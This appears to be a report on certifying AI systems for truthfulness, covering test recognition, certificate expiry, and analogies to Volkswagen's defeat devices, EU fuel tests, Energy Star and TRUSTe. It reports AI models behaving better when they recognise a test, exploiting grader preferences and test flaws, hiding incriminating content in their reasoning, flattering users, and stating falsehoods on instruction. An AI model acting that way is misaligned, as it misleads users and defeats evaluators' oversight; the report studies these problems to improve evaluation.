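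Training that rewards cheating can also make a model respond more strongly to what its grader prefers. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and a version of it that others had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. Learning what the grader preferred shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86.

These results do not predict how often a finished product would lie. The o3 versions came from a run that aimed only at improving abilities and included no safety training. The experiment also put beliefs about the grader into the models, so it did not test whether they would notice a certifier's test by themselves. But it makes it more plausible that a model could behave better on a truthfulness test than in ordinary use. A model that has learned to please graders would presumably do well on the test, because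 it is fairly obvious what the grader rewards. It might behave differently in a conversation with no apparent grader, or where it expected a pleasing answer to be rated higher than a true one.

Such a model is also hard to correct. Højmark and colleagues warn that if a certifier fails it and the developer trains it on similar questions, the model may learn only what graders reward in that setting. It could then pass the next test without becoming more truthful elsewhere.

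### What this means for a truthfulness score

The experiments by Järviniemi and by Højmark measured attacks and broken promises, not wrong answers to factual questions. How relevant they are to a truthfulness certificate depends on why a system states falsehoods.

Errors from ignorance should not depend on whether the model recognises the test. A model that has never learned the date of a treaty can't produce it just because an examiner is asking. Such errors add equally to f₀ and f₁, so they cancel out of the formula. In the earlier example, if the model lacks the facts for 2% of questions and guesses wrongly, those errors appear both in the test and in ordinary use. Only the other 4 percentage points of error can disappear when the model detects a test.

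Those other errors include false reassurance, false claims to have finished a task and sales talk that the model has the information to correct. They also include mistakes it could have avoided by reasoning for longer or admitting doubt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example of each kind. When instructed to assert something it knew to be false, the model complied more often than other recent Claude models if it judged the harm to be low. It also attempted more factual questions than Mythos 5, and got more right but also more wrong. A model could admit ignorance more readily in a test than in ordinary use.

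Anthropic found these faults through its own tests, so test recognition doesn't hide everything. Still, a certifier has more reason to trust a score from plain factual questions than one from staged conversations in which the system could gain by misleading the user. These conversations also tend to look more like tests.

### Making tests more realistic

Evaluators can try to stop a model from recognising a test by making test conversations look like real ones, as UK AISI has been trying to do in its own tests of model behaviour. This is easier in one respect for a truthfulness certifier, who can copy a real user's question about tenancy law word for word, whereas a test that tempts a model into sabotage needs an elaborate story. Sampling real conversations after release would go further.

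A certifier could check how realistic its test is by mixing test conversations with real ones and asking the model to sort them. If the model did no better than chance, it would be less likely to recognise the test while taking it. Success at sorting would be harder to interpret, because the model might notice signs of a test only when asked to look for them. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the purpose of their exercise, it identified a test of its conduct in 45% of cases, but it had raised that possibility unprompted in only 2% of runs.

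The certifier could also ask the same questions in two settings, one resembling an exam and the other ordinary use, and compare the error rates. This would be practical for common falsehoods. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 4%, by the usual statistical standard, the certifier would need about 1,100 questions in each setting. If the rates differed, the certifier would know that appearances affect the score and could report the higher error rate. If they did not, the model might be equally truthful in both settings, or it might have recognised both as tests. Telling the model that the user is real would not rule this out, since it may still treat the conversation as a test. Højmark and colleagues used training documents instead of instructions partly because a capable model may recognise a stated preference as a test.

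Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects it is in a simulation, because some models voice the same suspicion in real use. A certifier could likewise count a falsehood against a system whether or not the system had recognised the test. A clean result would deserve less weight if the system had recognised the test.

### Looking inside the model

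Examining a model's internal activity could reveal that it recognises a test even when its answers don't mention this. But a probe like the one Heidari and colleagues used shows only that the activity differs between tests and ordinary use, not that the difference affects the model's answers. To establish that, a certifier would have to alter the activity and see whether the answers changed.

Heidari and colleagues took a step in this direction by pushing the internal activity of four of their models towards the pattern typical of tests. The models then mentioned testing more often, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Pushing the other way did not consistently reduce such remarks, which were already rare. Strong pushes sometimes damaged the models so badly that they returned empty answers. The researchers scored only what the models said about testing, but a certifier would need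 to know whether the models became less honest. Anthropic has suppressed signs of test recognition inside Claude Mythos Preview as part of its safety assessment, so developers can already run experiments of this kind. A certifier could run them with factual questions and count the extra falsehoods, if any, though it would have to check that the intervention had not simply made the model less competent.

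Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, but a lack of suspicious remarks is only weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised the test. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 describes its rates of test recognition as "significant, and not always verbalized". OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its reasoning reveals, and less likely to include incriminating information.

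All these internal checks require access that a developer may not want to give. Ivanov guesses that Apollo could not examine the internals of Opus 4.6, which would help explain why Apollo could not go further. A certifier who could only send the model questions over the internet would be in the same position, so certification would have to require access to the model's internals.

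## How soon does a certificate go out of date?

Even a perfect test measures a system only as it was during the test, and the certificate can later go out of date in three ways. The developer can change the system by updating it, giving it new instructions or tools, or fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples). The test can become too easy to separate good systems from mediocre ones. And the standard can rise as AI systems improve, even if the certified system stays the same, because a falsehood counts as negligent if AI systems of the day should have recognised it.

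### When the system changes

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive and effective. Instead, the model became sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory of earlier conversations and newer data. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made matters worse because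 people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

OpenAI's usual checks before a release include fixed sets of test questions, safety tests, hands-on sessions with expert testers and a small user trial. The fixed tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests that decided a release measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against good results from the other checks. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

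The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday users' feedback and internal signals clearly showed that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

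The faulty version was therefore in use for about five days. A certifier that tested GPT-4o every month could easily have missed it. The certifier might not even have known that the model had changed, because OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. In about a year, OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, all under the name GPT-4o.

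Nobody knows whether the update would have failed a truthfulness test, because OpenAI published no falsehood rates for it. A model that agrees with mistaken people will state some falsehoods, but much flattery is opinion or encouragement, which no fact-checker could mark as false. At the time, OpenAI tested for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and seldom to stop a release. It has since promised to treat both problems as possible reasons to block a release, and to announce even subtle updates.

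A developer can also change how truthful a system is without retraining the model. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a simple instruction removed most of the false claims. Deleting such an instruction after certification could presumably undo much of the benefit in a minute. OpenAI found that in some cases a user's stored history made the flattery worse, so a certifier who tests a system with no history could miss problems that appear only after months of use.

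Sometimes the answer comes from a different model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's software flagged some questions as potentially harmful and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of the tasks, mostly on scientific questions. If Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 or flagged more questions, people would receive different answers even though Fable 5 had not changed.

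A model's accuracy also depends on how much computation it uses, and more computation doesn't always improve it. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that the model scored 33.4% on a visual reasoning test at its second-highest setting and 28.0% at its highest. A certifier therefore can't test a model at one setting and assume it will be at least as accurate at higher ones.

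### How quickly the risk adds up

Suppose that a developer updates a certified system eight times a year, and that each update has a 5% chance of dropping it below the standard. If the updates are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so before the year ends is

1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 0.34

If each update has a 5% chance of reducing the system's truthfulness and the certifier retests after every two updates, the chance of a drop between tests is 1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10. The 5% is invented, since developers do not publish such a figure, and the result depends heavily on it.

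| Chance that one update drops the system below the standard | Chance of a drop within two updates | Chance of a drop within eight updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 10% | 19% | 57% |

The chance that an update will make a system fail the standard must depend partly on how comfortably the system passed. If the standard allows false answers to 4% of questions, an update that raises the rate by half a percentage point will make a system that passed with 3.8% fail, but not one that passed with 1%.

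Retesting shortens the time a certificate stays wrong, though it does not make bad updates any rarer. Suppose that the eight updates arrive six and a half weeks apart, starting just after certification, and that each has a 5% chance of dropping the system below the standard. Suppose also that a drop lasts until a retest reveals it and the developer repairs the system. Without retests, the system spends about ten weeks of the year below the standard on average. With a flawless retest every 13 weeks, the average falls to about four weeks.

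Eight updates a year may be a low estimate. Google announced Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*), and Artificial Analysis noted that it was the company's fourth model in seven weeks. The previous one, Gemini 4 Carbon, was three weeks old, and on 9 November it was still available only to selected users (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). A certifier that started testing Carbon on the day Google announced it and took three weeks would have issued the certificate on the day Google announced Neon. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 between June and November.

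An attentive customer can see that an old certificate doesn't cover a new model, because the model has a new name. Customers get no such warning when a model is updated under its old name, or when a product switches to a newer model in the background, as a bank's chatbot might when the bank's supplier upgrades.

### Security certificates as snapshots

Security certification has had the same difficulty for decades. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, an accredited laboratory checks a product against requirements that its vendor has chosen, often from a standard list. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reports that the process takes months or even years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. At that speed, an AI developer would release several newer generations of a model before a certifier finished testing the original.

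The resulting certificate applies to one version in one configuration. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University in Czechia calls the accompanying document a snapshot of the product in the past. A buyer can learn from the document what the laboratory examined and left out, but not what anyone has discovered or changed since, or whether the certificate is still active.

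Janovsky and colleagues, from the same university, measured how many vulnerabilities in certified products become public after certification. They matched 5,356 current and archived certificates to a US government database of known vulnerabilities, and found at least one vulnerability for 362 of them. They left smartcards out of further analysis because that industry seldom reports to the database. Of the vulnerabilities they matched to the other products, 59% became public after certification. The automatic matching was about 89% accurate and probably missed many vulnerabilities.

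A certificate covers a fixed version of a product, so many of the flaws behind this figure were probably there when the laboratory examined it and were only discovered later. The figure therefore does not show that the products got worse. A truthfulness certificate could go out of date in the same way if researchers found a type of question that the certified system had always answered falsely. A certifier who retested only after updates would not re-examine a system that had not changed, even after such a discovery.

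A certificate can also go out of date when one of the product's components changes or turns out to be flawed. In 2017, researchers disclosed a flaw in a cryptographic software library used with chips made by Infineon. A memo sent to EU governments that June named two affected products. Janovsky and colleagues could trace the flaw to more than a hundred others by following the references from those products' certificates. But this method did not lead them to Estonia's identity card, because the card used the same library with a different chip. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in September, shortly before an election in which people could use the card to vote online. Many AI products are also built on another company's model, so one bad update to that model could invalidate many certificates at once. The certifier would need to know which products used the model.

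Common Criteria lets vendors make minor changes to a certified product through a shorter procedure, without repeating the whole evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 such updates for products with vulnerabilities disclosed after certification. One update, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was certified. Several others included the claim that a flaw lay outside the certificate's scope, but the reasons were in a report that the public cannot see.

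A truthfulness certifier would probably need a similar shortcut, since it could not run a full test on every system every few weeks. Evans and colleagues note that conversations with the previous version could help in testing a minor update, because people will probably use the new version in much the same way. But someone has to decide which updates are minor, and that judgment can be wrong, as it was when OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be subtle.

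### When the test becomes too easy

A test can lose its value even if the developer never changes the system. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in a January 2025 paper of the same name, the best model answered 8% correctly. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

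Tools such as web search account for some of the rise. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's results that shares the test's name. Safeguards can lower a score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 53% while refusing 9% of the questions. If those refusals counted as wrong, it answered about 58% of the remaining questions correctly.

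The exam measures expert knowledge, so a high score doesn't prove that a model is truthful. But the results show how quickly a pass mark can become outdated. No model would have reached a pass mark of 10% in January 2025, and the leading models would easily reach it today.

As scores approach the maximum, a test also becomes worse at telling systems apart. Suppose two systems give false answers to 4% and 2% of questions. On a test of 1,000 questions they make about 40 and 20 errors, and the worse system has less than a 1% chance of matching or beating the better one. If both then cut their error rates by 90%, they make about 4 and 2 errors. The worse system still gives twice as many false answers, but its chance of matching or beating the better one rises to about 27%. The certifier would need 10,000 questions to tell them apart as reliably as before.

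Mistakes in the answer key also matter more when falsehoods are rare. If 3% of the key is wrong, as in SimpleQA, a system that gives false answers 0.4% of the time would appear to do so about 3.4% of the time, and almost 90% of its apparent errors would be the certifier's mistakes.

The certifier might accept all this if every system really had become truthful enough. However, people probably ask harder questions as systems improve. Someone who once asked a chatbot for the capital of Australia may now ask it to compare two pension schemes. A test made up of the old questions would then show very few errors, even though people met many more in practice. New questions of the same difficulty wouldn't help, and harder ones would make it difficult to compare this year's scores with last year's.

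### When the standard rises

A standard based on comparison with other systems rises as those systems improve. Evans and colleagues welcome this because they expect AI systems to get better at obeying rules and at misleading people without breaking any fixed rule. Evaluators could also raise the accuracy score a statement must reach.

The effect on a system that never changes could be large. Suppose 3% of its statements are false, and other systems of the day could have recognised a third of these as false. Its rate of negligent falsehoods is then 1.0%, so it passes a standard that allows 1.2%. A year later, better systems could recognise two-thirds of the same falsehoods, so its rate is 2.0% and it would fail.

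An outdated standard can also mislead people who compare certificates. In this example, suppose that a new system makes false statements 2% of the time, and that current systems could recognise two-thirds of them. Its rate of negligent falsehoods is about 1.3%, so it fails. If the older system's certificate has not expired, a buyer could choose a certified system that makes 50% more false statements than the uncertified one. A seal alone would not reveal the difference in standards, but a certificate that gave its date and the edition of the standard would reveal it to a buyer who understood them.

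New tools can also raise the standard. Under Evans and colleagues' definition, whether a falsehood is negligent depends on what information the system could easily have accessed, including anything its developer should reasonably have provided. A system without web search might be excused for saying that a minister who resigned after its training ended is still in office. Once the developer adds web search, or once comparable systems all have it, the same answer becomes hard to excuse, even though it is no more wrong for the user than before.

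An expiry date would limit how far out of date a certificate could get, provided the certifier carried out the renewals, which certifiers in other fields have not always done. The right period depends on why the certificate goes out of date. A year might be reasonable for a standard that rises slowly, but yearly renewal could miss a change like the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released and rolled back in less than a week.

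### Are newer versions more truthful?

An old certificate can also understate how truthful a system has become. If developers generally make their systems more truthful, most updates will move a certified system further above the standard, and the assumed 5% chance of a drop may be too high. People who distrust a system because of its old results would then reject true answers.

Recent data partly support this argument. Fable 5 scored 40 on Artificial Analysis's test of knowledge and hallucination in June 2026, 7 points more than the previous leader. But the score combines the two, so the rise could come from knowing more as well as from stating fewer falsehoods. OpenAI's results on SimpleQA are clearer, since the newer of its two models made far fewer errors, mainly by declining to answer more often.

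Other results show that progress is uneven. Claude Mythos 5.1 got more factual questions right than Mythos 5, but also got more wrong. Some faults survive from one version to the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, which found the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" in an exercise with expert teams. Like earlier models, it overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

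None of this shows how often an ordinary update makes a system less truthful, because developers rarely publish error rates for each update on the same test. Systems will probably make fewer errors over the long term on questions like those in SimpleQA, but a certificate can still be wrong for months. Suppose a system passes with a falsehood rate of 3% when the limit is 4%. Its first update raises the rate by half, to 4.5%, and each of the next seven cuts it by a tenth. The rate falls to about 2.2% by the end of the year, but it is above the limit from the first update until the third, which is 13 weeks if the updates are six and a half weeks apart.

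If newer versions are usually better, a strict certificate has its own drawback. A hospital or government office that is allowed to buy only certified systems would have to keep using an old version while the certifier tested the new one, and its staff would still see falsehoods that the developer had already fixed. Because each change would require another test, the developer might put off small corrections until it had enough of them to justify the expense.

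## What happened in other industries when products were built to pass the test?

Cars are a useful case because instruments can measure a car's emissions both during an official test and on the road. Volkswagen broke the law with software that detected the test. Carmakers across Europe also tuned their cars to the official fuel test, largely within its rules, and the official figures became steadily less realistic. A truthfulness certifier would probably encounter legal tuning more often than illegal cheating, because most ways of raising a test score break no rule.

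### Volkswagen's defeat devices

In an official emissions test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a prescribed pattern of speeds. Drivers rarely follow that pattern on a road, and the test involves no steering or travel, so the car's software can infer that it is being tested. Volkswagen installed software on certain diesel cars that detected the test and turned on the full pollution controls only during it, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving the controls were less effective, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, at up to 40 times the legal limit. US law prohibits such software as a "defeat device".

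Yacobucci (2015), writing for the Congressional Research Service a week after the EPA made its accusation, estimated that nearly half a million vehicles emitted 10 to 40 times what the standards allowed. In the formula for test recognition, *r* was close to 1 and *s* close to 0, because the software recognized the test and seldom mistook an ordinary trip for one. The laboratory therefore missed almost all of the difference between how the engine ran in the test and how it ran on the road, and repeating the same test would have missed it again.

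Outsiders exposed the difference between Volkswagen's test results and its emissions on the road by measuring cars in use. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits a 2014 analysis by researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. Nitrogen oxide emissions were too high both in older cars and in newer ones with a different exhaust-cleaning system, so a fault in one technology could not easily explain the results. The findings raised questions that led the EPA and California's regulator to the software. The EPA's notice of violation, issued on 18 September 2015, covered model years 2009 to 2015, so some of the cars had been passing the test while polluting the air for about six years.

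The EPA then wrote to carmakers that it was adding checks for defeat devices to its own confirmatory tests, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. A test that departs from the published pattern is harder for software to recognise.

### Tuning cars to the fuel test

In 2009, the European Union set mandatory limits on carbon dioxide emissions from new cars. Laboratory tests determined whether a carmaker met its limit, as well as the fuel consumption figures that buyers saw in advertisements. Since nearly all the carbon in fuel becomes carbon dioxide, a car that burns 20% more fuel than its official figure also emits about 20% more carbon dioxide.

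Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, compared official figures with the fuel that about 1.3 million cars actually used, drawing on drivers' records, company fleets, motoring magazines and other sources in eight countries. They defined the gap as

gap = (road emissions − official emissions) / official emissions

The gap between official and road emissions grew from about 8% for cars of 2001 to 39% for those of 2017. Over the same period, the official average for new cars fell 30%, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. With the gap added back, emissions on the road fell only 10%, from about 184 grams per kilometre to about 165.

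Differences between drivers would not produce the rising trend. Drivers who log their fuel are not typical, and some may drive more economically than others, but that would distort every year's figure in much the same way. An earlier edition of the study also found that the gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, which suggests that the cars caused the rise, not the drivers.

The 2015 edition of *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues) estimated where the gap between laboratory and road results came from. Before the laboratory test, engineers let the car coast down on an outdoor track to measure air drag and rolling resistance, which the laboratory rollers then reproduce. Carmakers could choose favourable tyres, tracks and weather for this step, which explained about a quarter of the gap. More than half came from the laboratory session itself, where they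 could use a well-charged battery, special driving techniques and parts that differed from production cars, and could take advantage of instrument tolerances. About a tenth came from equipment such as air conditioning, which the test left out or only partly counted.

Another tenth came from technologies such as stop-start systems, which switch the engine off when the car is stopped. These save fuel, but the official driving pattern exaggerated how much. An AI developer could similarly make a real improvement on a kind of question that is common in a truthfulness test but rare in ordinary use. The production parts have a closer parallel in AI, since Meta's Llama 4 entry in the Chatbot Arena was also not the version people could download.

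Tietge and colleagues observed in 2015 that a carmaker who reported realistic figures was at a disadvantage against rivals who did not. The limits had also given carmakers more reason to report low figures. Official figures fell by about 1% a year before 2009 and by 3% to 4% a year afterwards, so carmakers met their 2015 target two years early. Some of that progress was real, but a regulator who looked only at the official figures would have thought the policy far more successful than it was.

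### A better test halved the gap

The EU replaced the old laboratory test with one that had a more dynamic driving pattern and stricter procedures. The new test applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later. Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry a meter that records how much fuel they burn and how far they travel, so the authorities no longer depend on volunteers.

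*Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) gave the first results, for 617,194 cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars emitted 23.7% more than their official figures and diesel cars 18.1% more, compared with about 40% under the old test in 2017. The European Commission concluded that the new test had roughly halved the gap. These early data came mainly from a few manufacturers and from heavier-than-average cars, which may have biased the result.

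*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) uses meter readings from about 8 million cars, weighted to match the cars sold. The table shows the results. Petrol and diesel cars include hybrids that cannot be plugged in.

| Year of first registration | Gap for petrol and diesel cars | Gap for plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

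For petrol and diesel cars, the new test brought a large and lasting improvement but did not close the gap. Some gap is unavoidable, since no laboratory can reproduce every road, load and driver. It is less certain whether the gap is growing again. In an earlier ICCT analysis of drivers' records, it rose from about 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022, but Díaz and colleagues used revised methods and estimated it at only 11% to 12% for 2021 to 2023. In 2015, Tietge and colleagues expected carmakers to find new loopholes and the gap to return to about 31% by 2025. The meter readings up to 2023 suggest this was too pessimistic for petrol and diesel cars.

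e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* reports that the carmakers' association ACEA dismissed the 14% estimate because drivers' records were "not fully representative" and only the meters were an official source. ACEA was right about the drivers' records, but the official meters show an even larger gap for the same years.

The Commission found that the average gap for petrol cars ranged from 10% to 32% depending on the manufacturer. This variation can mislead buyers about which car is more economical, whereas a gap of 19% for every car would leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose that one car has an official figure of 100 grams and a gap of 32%, and another has 115 grams and a gap of 10%. The first looks cleaner but emits 132 grams on the road, compared with about 127 for the second. Some of the range may reflect uneven data, since most manufacturers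 had reported few cars.

### Plug-in hybrids and a wrong assumption about use

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that its owner can charge from a socket, and an engine that takes over when the battery runs down. Its official figure depends on the *utility factor*, the share of distance that the rules assume people drive on electricity. In simplified form, with no exhaust emissions in electric mode,

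official emissions = (1 − utility factor) × emissions with the engine running

Suppose a car emits 160 grams per kilometre on petrol. Its official figure is 24 grams, based on the assumption that it drives 85% of its distance on electricity. If its owner seldom charges it and drives only 10% of the distance on electricity, it emits 144 grams, six times as much, so the official figure is wrong even if the laboratory measured both modes perfectly.

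These invented shares give almost the same averages as the latest data. According to *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road and 24 in official tests. A year earlier, the figures were 138 and 28. Road emissions rose by only 5%, so most of the increase in the percentage gap came from the fall in the official figure.

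The discrepancy is large enough to matter for the climate. electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) estimates that 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide go uncounted each year. This figure assumes that each of the 840,000 plug-in hybrids registered in a year travels 240,000 kilometres, so it covers the uncounted emissions of one year's new cars over their whole lives.

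The Commission had planned to correct the utility factor in two steps, starting in 2025. The 2024 cars predate the first step, so they cannot show whether it worked. Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026) reports that on 28 November 2026, a day before the second step was due, the Commission announced that it would postpone that step until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. The Commission says this gives manufacturers time to invest in better vehicles and an incentive to extend their electric range. Germany's car industry association welcomed the delay. Member states and the European Parliament can still object.

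By then the authorities had meter readings from millions of cars, so they were not held back by a lack of information. A certifier that found a flaw in its own test could face similar resistance to fixing it, because the correction would lower the scores of products already on the market.

### What the other remedies could catch

The EU also began to measure cars' air pollutants on the road with portable equipment, which removes the laboratory conditions that software like Volkswagen's depends on. But these tests covered pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. Tietge and colleagues recommended in 2015 that the EU extend them to carbon dioxide, because the tests could not otherwise narrow the fuel gap.

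National authorities must also check the official carbon dioxide figures by testing cars already in service. This can reveal that a manufacturer submitted an unusually good car or reported the wrong number. It is less useful when the official test is unrealistic, because an ordinary car may reproduce the unrealistic figure. Agencies that physically test cars also test only small numbers of them. Britain's vehicle standards agency, the DVSA, reported results for 33 vehicles from its 2023 programme.

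Meters cover far more cars, with about 9 million cars and 900,000 vans in the European Environment Agency's latest dataset. The Commission's rules let authorities use the readings to decide which models to test, but the readings do not by themselves change any official figure. The Commission has been considering a mechanism that would adjust each manufacturer's results from 2030 if the gap grew. Díaz and colleagues argue that it could start in 2027.

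Official figures still overstate the industry's progress. Díaz and colleagues estimate that average official emissions from new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while average emissions on the road fell by only 15%. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official average fell by 16% and the road average by 1%, so nearly all the real reduction came from people buying electric cars.

The road estimates may somewhat understate the fall in emissions, because they use drivers' records for 2018 and meters for 2023, and the meters show a larger gap. If the drivers' records made 2018 emissions look 6% too low, which is about the difference between the two sources in recent years, the true fall in road emissions would be about 20%, still well short of 28%.

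### Energy Star and certification on paper

Carmakers had to submit cars, but Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, once relied mostly on manufacturers' written claims. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, secretly tested the certification process and published the results in 2010 as *Energy Star Program*. Investigators set up four fake manufacturers and applied for certification of 20 products that did not exist, with invented claims about energy savings.

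Energy Star certified fifteen of the fake products GAO submitted, including a petrol-powered alarm clock, and rejected only two. GAO concluded that the programme was "for the most part a self-certification program" and vulnerable to fraud. Wendt notes in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* that some of the products were less ridiculous than the clock but had better performance data than anything on the market. Those unusually good results helped the applications when they should have prompted a check.

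Governments also used the Energy Star label to decide which appliances qualified for tax credits and rebates, including about $300 million for state programmes under the 2009 economic stimulus law. After the investigation, Energy Star began to require tests by recognised laboratories and approval by independent certification bodies.

GAO's investigation shows that the programme accepted false applications, but not how many real products carried false claims. Genuine manufacturers had reputations to lose, and competitors might test their products. The case is still a warning about the US purchasing rule for truthful language models, which also lets agencies rely on vendors' documents. Independent tests would stop a purely fictitious claim, but a developer could still tune a real system to the test, as the carmakers did, and a certifier might not refuse a company that pays it.

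### How far the comparison with AI goes

Instruments can measure the mass of exhaust gas, so two competent laboratories that test the same car on the same trip should get nearly the same answer, and a manufacturer who disputes it can repeat the measurement. A truthfulness certifier has to judge statements, and judges can disagree, as Liang and colleagues found with misleading statements. Checking for plain errors, such as a wrong date, is much more like measuring exhaust, and a certifier could defend those results with similar confidence.

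Outside researchers could also investigate Volkswagen without its help, using cars, roads and portable equipment. Others have repeated the exercise on a larger scale. *Road Tested* combined on-road measurements of 541 diesel cars, supplied by European organisations, governments and a commercial provider. Outsiders can test a publicly available AI system even more cheaply, by sending it thousands of questions. But those questions may still look like a test to the AI system, whereas a car driven by a researcher on a public road is in ordinary use.

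AI truthfulness has no simple equivalent of the fuel meter, which adds up fuel and distance automatically, without anyone having to make a judgement. A record of everything an AI system said would not show which statements were false, so any check on deployed systems would also need someone or something to judge them.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognize emissions tests, which gave regulators something specific to find and ban. A similar ban might deter a dishonest AI developer, but it would not stop a model from recognizing tests if it had learned to do so in training.

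Car regulators also had more time to act. They could accuse Volkswagen more than a year after the first suspicious measurements because the same cars were still on the road. Meter data for cars registered in 2023 came out in 2025. If findings about an AI system took that long, few people would still be using the system when they came out.

The mistake about plug-in hybrids carries over most directly, because it did not depend on how anyone measured exhaust. A truthfulness score is also an average over an assumed pattern of use. Suppose that a system gives false answers to 1% of easy questions and 11% of hard ones. If the certifier assumes that 90% of questions are easy, the official rate is

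0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%

If half of the questions people actually ask are hard, the rate in use is 6%, even though the developer has not cheated and every test answer was marked correctly. Publishing the two rates separately would let someone who mostly asks hard questions see that the relevant figure is 11%.

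## Why do certifiers approve what they should refuse?

Carmakers misled buyers by gaming the test, but a certifier can also mislead people when nobody games it. Companies that don't deserve certification may apply, and the certifier may depend on their fees. It may also examine something other than what the public cares about, or let applicants do the examining themselves.

### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

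In the early 2000s, TRUSTe was the best-known seller of seals that websites displayed on their registration and checkout pages. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether sites with a seal deserved more trust. He drew about half a million popular websites from a large US internet provider's records and compared TRUSTe's member list with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs each site offered and scanned for spyware.

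| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified by TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Not certified | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

If certified sites had been like the rest, about 23 of them would have failed SiteAdvisor's tests, so the 50 failures are very unlikely to be chance. Edelman also derives from Bayes' rule the condition for a certificate to be good news at all:

P(certified | trustworthy) > P(certified | untrustworthy)

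TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

Economists call this adverse selection. A seal is worth most to a company that customers would otherwise avoid. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, so a dubious site that applied risked little more than a fee of up to $7,999 a year.

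The same thing could happen to a truthfulness certificate. In the opening example, the probability that a certified system was truthful fell from 0.76 to 0.44 when only a fifth of applicants were truthful. Adverse selection can produce that mix of applicants even when half of all systems are truthful. Suppose 200 of 1,000 truthful systems and 800 of 1,000 untruthful ones apply. At the same pass rates of 95% and 30%, the certifier approves 190 truthful systems and 240 untruthful ones, so 44% of certified systems are truthful. Of the 1,570 systems without a certificate, 810 are truthful, or 52%. Buyers would then be more likely to get a truthful system by choosing one without a certificate. With these pass rates, that is true whenever untruthful developers are more than about 3.2 times (95/30) as likely to apply as truthful ones.

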